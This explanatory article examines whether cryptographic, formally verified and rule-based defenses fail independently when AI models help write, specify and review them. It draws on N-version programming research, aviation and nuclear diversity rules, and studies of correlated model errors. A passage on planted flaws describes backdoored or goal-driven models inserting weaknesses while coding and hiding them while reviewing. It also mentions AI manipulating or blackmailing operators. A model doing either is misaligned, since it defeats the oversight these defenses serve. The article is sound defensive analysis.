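# Do cryptographic, verified and rule-based defenses stay independent of AI models that help write and check them?

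## What a non-learned defense is and where AI enters it

A non-learned defense is a safeguard that runs on fixed mathematics, code or rules and contains no trained model. The most familiar kind is cryptography, such as the protocol in the Signal messaging app, which scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can read it. A second kind is formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as its designers specified. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of a computer's software that keeps one program out of another's memory. The third kind is the fixed rule, such as a hospital policy that only staff who treat a patient can open that patient's record.

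Engineers rely on these defenses when AI systems fail because the two should fail for different reasons. A language model's behavior comes from training, and testing cannot rule out bad behavior on untested inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) cites ChatGPT, whose safety precautions users bypassed within a day of release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for several months. Persuasive wording cannot make a cipher reveal a message or change the answer a fixed access policy gives.

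That expectation formed when people wrote the ciphers, proofs and policies. AI models now do a good part of this work, and one model may contribute to several layers at once. The concern is common-mode failure, in which two or more safeguards fail from one shared cause. Designers want failures to be independent, so that knowing one safeguard has failed does not change the chance that another has.

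### Checking a proof without trusting its author

The case for independence is strongest for verified software, which comes with a proof that its code meets a specification. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover.

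Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, consider it quite easy to write a specification under which nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A person or a model then writes the login program, along with a proof that leads in small logical steps from the program's text to the specification. The checker goes through the steps and rejects the proof if any of them does not follow. The trusted base in this example includes the checker, the tool that turns the program into machine instructions, the hardware, and the specification. The hardware is included because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken some formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips underneath. The specification is included because nothing in the proof can show that it captures what its author meant.

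Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, based their argument on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be extremely hard. Checking a proof takes little computation. The verifier for Metamath, a long-established proof system, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. They argued that it therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. Even a hostile superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, they reasoned, so people could safely use its proofs whether or not its goals match theirs.

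Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Verified systems like seL4 had taken people enormous effort to produce, so they wanted AI to do the last two steps, writing "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". Dalrymple and colleagues put the same idea in a larger scheme that includes a "world model", a mathematical description of how a system affects its surroundings. The scheme needs one because a requirement such as "no pedestrian is hurt" concerns outcomes in the world, which can't be determined from a program's outputs alone. They agree with the earlier paper that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so people need to understand those lines but don't have to read the system or its proof.

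This is a good argument, but it only removes the need to trust the code and the proof. The specification must still be trusted. A computer that refuses every login satisfies the specification above. So does one that admits an employee who left last year, if whoever wrote the specification forgot to say that closing an account makes its credentials invalid. The checker accepts a correct proof in both cases. It cannot check the specification itself, and even the original proposals involved AI in preparing it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of this step, with AI helping to make sure that nothing was missing. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to suggest specifications, critique them and find cases where two candidates differ.

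The question of independence also applies to the software that checks proofs. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has a small official checker called the kernel. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean project listed several alternative kernels, including two written in Rust and one in Lean itself, and argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss. This is sensible, but the extra kernels help only to the extent that their developers did not make the same mistakes.

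The size of the trusted base varies a good deal with the design. SampCert, a verified privacy library that Amazon uses, produces its final code with a custom extraction tool, so its trusted base includes that tool but not Lean's compiler. The verification language Dafny relies on an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be met. The Lean talk describes Dafny's trusted base as vast.

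Much of the encryption in use and most access policies have no machine-checked proof. Proof therefore offers these defenses no direct protection against a mistaken or hostile author, and their independence from AI models has to come from another source.

### The four routes

AI can affect a non-learned defense without being part of it when it runs. There are four routes.

The first is **writing code**, along with proofs. AI is attractive here mostly because it saves time. According to the Lean talk, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified a safety component of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, handled the routine cases and proof repairs, while Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.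 Signal is also working with the Lean project's nonprofit and a foundation of Tegmark's to verify both the Signal protocol and the code that implements it, and AI is one of the tools they list.

The second route is **writing specifications**. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets developers write Lean specifications in the comments of their Rust code. The team designed it for AI agents, and Google's coding agent Antigravity has already used it to write low-level Rust code and prove that code sound. When one agent writes the program, the specification and the proof, the checker still establishes that the program and the specification agree. It does not establish that either matches what people wanted, and nobody other than the agent may have checked that.

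The third is **auditing designs and settings**. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case where author and auditor come from one model family. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a review of past incidents on its chat service, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs responsible. The company attributes those bugs to its engineers, so the result is evidence that Claude notices things people miss. It does not show how often Claude catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is the number that matters for independence.

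The fourth route is **training operators**, the people who set the rules, approve changes and respond to alarms. Tegmark and Omohundro treated people as a weak point and warned that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Operators can also make mistakes without being manipulated. Suppose an administrator learned from an assistant what a safe access policy looks like, and the lessons left something out. If the same assistant then drafts a policy with the same gap, the administrator may well approve it. The evidence for this route is weaker than for the other three.

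Companies report that AI writes a large share of their code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) adds that Google's engineers approve this code, and that agents at the payments company Stripe write all the code in more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that are merged, or accepted, each week. On GitHub, the largest host of such code, more than 40% of September's pull requests began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to the company's own count, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

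Outside measurements are much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI use in about a thousand repositories and found them in 8.8% of merged pull requests in the first quarter of 2026 and 16.4% in the second. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that, in software it classes as critical open source, the share of pull requests co-authored by an AI agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

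These numbers count different things, so they do not conflict. Google's covers new code inside one company, while GitHub's covers drafts, including those that nobody accepted. The outside studies detect only AI use that leaves a visible mark, so they probably undercount. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) concludes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured, and none of these sources separates out code for encryption libraries or access controls. The critical open-source figure is the closest available, and at one change in ten and rising, it is already high enough to make the question practical.

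### How two layers come to share a flaw

Two pieces of work by the same author do not necessarily share a flaw. A flaw can spread in at least three ways, and a check that works against one may do little against another.

One way a defense can depend on the model is through a **shared misunderstanding**. Suppose a model handles closed accounts wrongly. It writes a login program that lets former employees in, leaves the same condition out of the specification, and misses the same omission when it reviews the company's access policy. The three documents need not have any text in common, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The proof also succeeds, because the program does meet its specification. Catching the error requires a reader, human or machine, who does not share the misunderstanding.

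Another is **copied or ported code**, which can keep the flaws of the original. A model may reproduce a faulty passage from its training data in two places, or translate an old library into a new language, bugs included. Verification can make such code look safer than it is, because a program can be proven equivalent to the original and still contain the original's errors. When Dalrymple and colleagues discuss translation from C to Rust, they ask for a proof of equivalence and also a proof that the new program is free of specified classes of security vulnerability. Copied flaws do give defenders one advantage, since someone who finds the bug in one place can search for related bugs elsewhere.

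The last is a **flaw planted on purpose**, either by an attacker who has tampered with a model's training or by a model that pursues a harmful goal. Such a model could insert a weakness while writing and then fail to report it while reviewing. Testing the model beforehand may not help much, because someone can give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. Failure rates are also much less informative here, because the attacker chooses the moment and can arrange for two layers to fail on the same input. Even so, if the specification is right and the trusted base is sound, a planted flaw that violates the specification cannot get past the proof checker, so an attacker would do better to plant the flaw in the specification.

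### What a small shared cause does to the odds

The value of a second layer depends heavily on whether it fails independently of the first. If two layers each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. This is standard reasoning in safety engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues state the general rule that two parts, each failing at most 1 time in *n*, fail together at most 1 time in *n*² if their failures are independent.

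Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that brings down both. That cause strikes with probability 0.001. Each layer's remaining failures have probability 0.009 and are still independent of the other's. The chance of a joint failure is then

0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. Joint failure has become nearly eleven times as likely, although each layer taken alone is exactly as reliable as before, and a test of either layer by itself would show no change. The definition of independence no longer holds either: once one layer has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is about 11%, where it used to be 1%.

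The one-tenth share is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The true share could be smaller or much larger, but there are reasons to doubt that it is zero: separately written versions of one program have failed together more often than they would by chance, and different AI models make some of the same mistakes.

Whatever share of failures comes from a shared cause, it affects which improvements help most. If engineers halve the probability of failures specific to each layer, from 0.009 to 0.0045, the chance of joint failure falls only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 980. Halving the probability of the shared cause instead reduces it to about 1 in 1,720. Adding a third layer of the same quality, open to the same shared cause, reduces it only to about 1 in 999, whereas with three independent layers it would be 1 in 1,000,000.

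## What aviation and nuclear power learned about independent versions

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power faced the problem of shared failures decades before AI wrote code. A spare pump protects against wear because two pumps rarely wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program doesn't protect against design mistakes because it contains the same ones. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams separately write the program from the same specification, which is usually an ordinary document rather than a formal one. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give.

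Writing a program several times is expensive, so the method stayed mostly within safety-critical industries. Now that language models have made programs cheap to write, people have started to experiment with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). That makes the old evidence on whether separate versions fail independently useful again.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

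Two computer scientists, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, ran the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, and published it in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Existing systems and proposals depended on that assumption. By then Airbus was running two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using two to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Some proponents expected voting to make up for less reliable versions, and someone even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

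Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and the researchers had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another but let them use any reference books, as separate companies would. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the set was different for each program so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

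The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared 241 values from each run with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

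Some joint failures will happen by chance even if failures are independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. Let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be the failure rates of the programs. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, *P*₁, is the sum of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all the programs, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. At the observed failure rates, two or more programs should fail on about 127 inputs in a million. The actual count was roughly ten times as high. The researchers calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed and expected counts, of 100.51. A score above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

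The faults show how people who never spoke to each other could make the same mistake. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

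Voting still helped. The average group of three programs produced a wrong majority answer, or no majority, on about 4 in 100,000 inputs, which was about seventeen times better than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, that rate would have been about 1 in a million. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

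### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a leading advocate of the method, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They called the programming process casual, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small, with a specification of only six pages. In their own experiment, six teams worked from a 64-page specification, each writing a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

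Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly argued that counting identical faults does not measure independence. A voter compares outputs, and two different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause both to fail on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their own data arose this way. The UCLA group had reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence, so its result could not contradict theirs. They added that the 64-page specification described the algorithms in detail, which left the six UCLA teams little room to differ.

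They could also cite a replication by a group that was led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA and included one of the critics. The group collected the same kind of data on 20 programs developed by a process close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether failures were independent. The critics could still be right that a stricter process leaves fewer shared faults, but as of 1990 nobody had run a controlled comparison to test this. Both sides relied on students and fairly short programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only what their data supported, which was that independence failed for this problem and that nobody should therefore count on the extreme reliability independence would imply. They did not say that engineers should stop using several versions.

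### Why strangers fail on the same inputs

A year before the journal paper appeared, NASA had published a mathematical explanation by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They started from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose program fails on input *x*. Now pick two of these people at random, with no contact between them. On input *x*, both of their programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². Nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all the inputs that occur in use:

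P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if two people wrote them in complete isolation.

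Suppose that all programmers handle 98% of inputs correctly, but half of them get each of the other 2% wrong. The average failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 in 100. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0001 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, as with the two layers earlier. The variance in the failure rate across inputs adds 0.0049, so the true figure is 0.005, or 1 in 200. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard 2%, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 1% to 50%.

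Extra versions help less than expected because programmers tend to find the same inputs difficult. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, a single version fails 2 times in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below 1 in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate would take seventeen versions. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee chose these distributions of difficulty for illustration, because nobody had yet measured one.

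The model applies to AI authors with one change. If a single language model writes both versions, the relevant population is all the programs that language model might produce, rather than all programmers. In the extreme case, the language model makes the same mistake every time, so θ is either 0 or 1 for each input. Then θ² equals θ, and a second version adds nothing. Real language models vary from one attempt to the next, so the benefit of a second version should lie somewhere between zero and what two unrelated people would provide, but the exact amount has to be measured.

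### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both authors come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They let the two versions come from different methods, for example different programming languages or testing regimes, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, the formula becomes

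P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This gives engineers a reason to require their teams to work in different ways, as well as keeping them apart.

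To see how large the effect can be, suppose as in the earlier example that each version fails on half of its hard inputs, which make up 2% of all inputs. This time, the hard inputs can differ between the two versions.

| How the two versions come about | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| One author who repeats every mistake | 1 in 100 |
| Two authors with the same hard inputs | 1 in 200 |
| Two methods that share a tenth of their hard inputs | 1 in 2,000 |
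| Independent failures | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two methods with no hard inputs in common | 0 |

Using different methods is a large improvement even when they are not fully independent. But to do as well as independent methods in this example, the two methods can share no more than one in fifty of their hard inputs.

In practice, nobody knows the covariance beforehand. Littlewood and Miller showed only that two versions could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in the data from the 27 programs and negative only in a second, rather contrived dataset, and they saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. If one method produces programs that fail much more often than the other's, the pair may also be less reliable than two versions made by the better method. The same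 reservations apply to running several proof checkers side by side.

### What the aviation rules require of a tool

Testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that aircraft need. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected in the life of an entire fleet, which engineers usually translate as a chance of 1 in a billion per hour. By a formula that Littlewood and colleagues give, engineers must see a safety system handle about 46,000 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, as they did for the British reactor Sizewell B. By the same formula, 1 in a billion per hour would take 4.6 billion hours of running without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming that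 versions fail independently at this level either.

Aviation authorities therefore do not simply multiply the failure rates of separate versions. Under the 1992 guidelines, a company could offer several versions in place of some other assurance work, but had to demonstrate the specific benefit it claimed. Airbus put diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, though it did not rely on that diversity for certification. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams separate would have limited communication between software and systems engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defense against errors in the requirements. If a specification is wrong, every version written from it can be wrong in the same way, and people who talk to each other are more likely to notice the error.

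The current standard for airborne software, DO-178C, and its companion for tools, DO-330, both date from 2011. Under them, a company qualifies a tool by showing that it is reliable enough for its job. The standards mainly distinguish tools that can insert an error into the flying software, such as code generators, from tools that can only miss an error, such as test analyzers. For the most critical software, a tool that can insert errors must meet the strictest of DO-330's five levels of rigor, while a tool that can only miss errors must meet the least strict. The latter requirement rises by one level if the company also uses the tool's results to skip other checks.

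A tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output in another way. A language model that drafts flight-control code needs no qualification if engineers then carry out every review and test they would apply to a colleague's work. But if the company drops a required review because a model has already read the code, that model does need to be qualified. A general-purpose language model would probably be very hard to qualify, because its developer cannot trace its behavior back to written requirements the way a code generator's developer can. The practical course is to leave the model unqualified and check its output, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed doing with a proof from an untrusted author.

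For many checks on critical software, DO-178C requires independence in an organizational sense, meaning that someone other than the developer has to do the checking, or a tool has to do the equivalent. A developer and a checker who both rely on the same AI model could meet this requirement as written and still share the model's misunderstanding.

### Nuclear rules on shared tools

Nuclear guidance addresses sharing more directly. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides diversity into six kinds:

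- **Human:** different people design, install or maintain the systems.
- **Design:** the systems solve the same problem by different approaches.
- **Software:** separate groups with different key staff write the programs.
- **Functional:** the systems do different physical things that both help, such as two unrelated ways of cooling the reactor.
- **Signal:** the systems respond to different measurements, such as pressure and neutron flux.
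- **Equipment:** the hardware differs enough to make a common failure much less likely.

Preckshot cited the 1986 experiment as a reason for caution about software diversity, though he called the data very sparse. He also warned that a different manufacturer's name does not guarantee different equipment, because two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under their own labels. The warning also applies to AI, since two coding assistants from different companies may run on the same underlying model. In discussing equipment, Preckshot also noted that computers with different architectures force engineers to use different compilers and other supporting software.

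A later NRC report, *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010), set out strategies for combining such differences and a way to score them. NRC staff say in their guidance that nobody has benchmarked the scoring method and that it should not be the sole basis for a claim of adequate diversity.

That guidance, NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), has the rule most relevant to a shared AI model. An applicant may argue that two parts of a digital control system are so different that reviewers need not consider a common-mode failure of both. One condition is that the parts do not share "engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both or all portions". On the plain wording, a model that wrote the code or drafted the specifications for both parts would count as lost diversity,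 even if two teams with no contact had used it. This is an inference from a general rule that does not single out AI.

If a sound proof checker or an exhaustive test stands between the model and the finished system, an applicant can rightly argue that the model's coding errors would not affect both parts. That argument does not cover errors in a specification that the model also wrote.

An applicant that cannot show enough diversity can still seek approval in three ways. It can test the device on every possible combination and sequence of inputs, if the device is simple enough. It can provide another means of doing the job, such as an existing system of a different kind or an operator who acts by hand. It can also assume that the common-mode failure happens and show that the plant would still stay within its safety limits. The last two options do not require an estimate of how likely that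 failure is, an estimate that the NRC staff believes traditional design analysis cannot provide.

A company that wants to keep using the diversity argument could give each part to a different AI model. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, this helps to the extent that inputs that are hard for one model are easy for the other, so the benefit depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

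## How often different AI models make the same mistake

Researchers have plenty of data on shared mistakes from quiz questions, less from models that judge other models' answers, and least from code.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. Two good models usually agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

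Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, random picking would produce 12.7% agreement, but the models actually agreed 42.3% of the time. Two models with nothing in common could still agree more often than random picking would predict, because question writers include wrong answers that look right and both models could choose the same one. If the answer key is mistaken, two models that give the correct answer are also counted as sharing an error.

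More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more than accuracy. Tricky questions could again explain part of this, since a model that answers all the ordinary questions correctly can only fail the tricky ones and those with wrong answer keys. Still, a buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than they expect.

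For layered defenses, whether two models are wrong on the same input matters more than whether they give the same wrong answer. Studies of judging panels measure whether models are wrong on the same inputs.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Developers often ask several models to judge a piece of work, for example by choosing the better of two answers, and then count the votes. To see how much evidence the votes contain, suppose that *k* judges make errors with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The variance of the panel's average error is then

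(σ² / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For *n* independent judges the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) built a panel of ten judges by giving five small models two different prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise that number to at most 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

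The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation but, as Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Kohli measured that separately and found that the majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation of nine independent judges with the same error rates, facing questions of the same difficulty, predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Some of these 51 may be differences of convention rather than mistakes. "Right" meant the majority view of 100 people, and in about half of the unanimous errors the models marked a contradiction where most people did not.

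Better judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the items, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Mixing in weaker models raised that number but didn't improve accuracy. A panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

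A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied models that return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the items where one such model, Jev, made its most confident errors, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's.

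### Code that models write and check

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the missile-launch specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

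The average agent's program failed on 387 inputs, compared with about 700 for the average student's program in 1986. With three programs voting, the average group of agents' programs failed on 131 inputs, compared with about 40 for the students' groups. The agents' programs were more reliable individually but gained less from voting. This comparison is rough because the two teams of researchers used different test inputs and reference programs.

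*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing twelve models on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt.

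Other researchers have tested whether a model can find flaws in its own code, and whether a second model does better. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked five models for security-sensitive code and used an SMT solver to prove that some of it was exploitable. They then gave 89 of the flawed programs back to the models that had written them for a security review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then correct their own and each other's solutions without running them.

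Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, which had also planted five errors in each. He compared two reviews by new Claude sessions with one review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and asked each model to write tests for the same task, either in the conversation where it had written the code or in a new one that contained only the task description.

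| Experiment | Flaws | Missed by the same model | Missed with a second model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Security flaws in 89 programs | 21% | Not tested |
| Xiang and colleagues | 33 failing programs by GPT-5.5 | 36% | 21% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 10 failing programs by Claude | 70% | 70% |
| Song | 150 planted errors, two reviews | 57% | 43% |
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Faulty programs, tests written after the code | 86% | Not tested |
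| Konstantinou and colleagues | Faulty programs, tests from the description alone | 75% | Not tested |

The rows can't be compared because some flaws were harder to find than others. Konstantinou and colleagues kept the faulty programs that were hardest to catch. Blain and Noiseux, who founded the company behind their detection tool, told the models to look for security problems. All 89 programs had one, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

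Within a row, a second model family usually helped, but some of the benefit may have come from its being a better reviewer. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of them, but Claude was also much better at these problems, solving 91% alone against GPT-5.5's 72%. GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's ten failing programs, as many as Claude did, and broke 13 of Claude's working ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, likewise found that models often reject code that meets its requirements. Anthropic's review of its own incidents left open how often Claude catches mistakes that Claude made. These results bear directly on that question, but ten failures are too few to support a firm figure.

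The same doubt applies to Song's result. On the 29 pieces where he could make the comparison, one review by each model together found 82 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. His scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because it matched the wording of each review against descriptions in Korean, and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first round were in English.

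Even so, in Song's data the two models' misses overlapped more than chance would predict. Claude's review missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's missed 86. Both missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about (94 × 86) / 150 = 54 if their misses had been independent.

One improvement in the table needed no second model. Hiding the code from the model that wrote the tests raised the share of faults it caught from 14% to 25%, while asking it to reason step by step made no real difference. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related effect: models miss errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from somebody else. Part of what looks like a permanent blind spot therefore arises because the model can see its own work, and developers can easily remove that part.

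### From quizzes and judging to security flaws

The studies most relevant to security test whether a model catches flaws in code it wrote itself. Blain and Noiseux did this, as did *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), in which two small open models caught 92% of the vulnerabilities in their own code. Xiang and colleagues and Konstantinou and colleagues ran the same kind of test, but on ordinary bugs. Song's planted errors are weaker evidence, because a model that can insert an error on request can presumably recognize it as one, whereas the administrator's assistant overlooked closed accounts entirely.

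Several other studies cover either writing code or checking it, but not both. On writing, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found 17 classes of vulnerability in code from three models, nine of which appeared in code from all three. In Blain and Noiseux's larger test, all seven models made the same mistake of writing C code that calculates how much memory it needs without checking whether the result is too large for the computer to represent.

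*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested models as reviewers and found some samples that none of them got right. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) found clearer differences between models in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, which used real vulnerabilities from Airbnb's code. When shown the 40 changes that had introduced a vulnerability, GPT-5.5 caught 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 18%. When the models searched whole repositories for 49 known vulnerabilities, Sonnet did best, with 71%. In three of those cases, GPT-5.5 opened the file that contained a well-known unsafe call and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably flagged that kind of call. The study didn't test code written by models, so it can't show whether a model overlooks the flaws it tends to produce.

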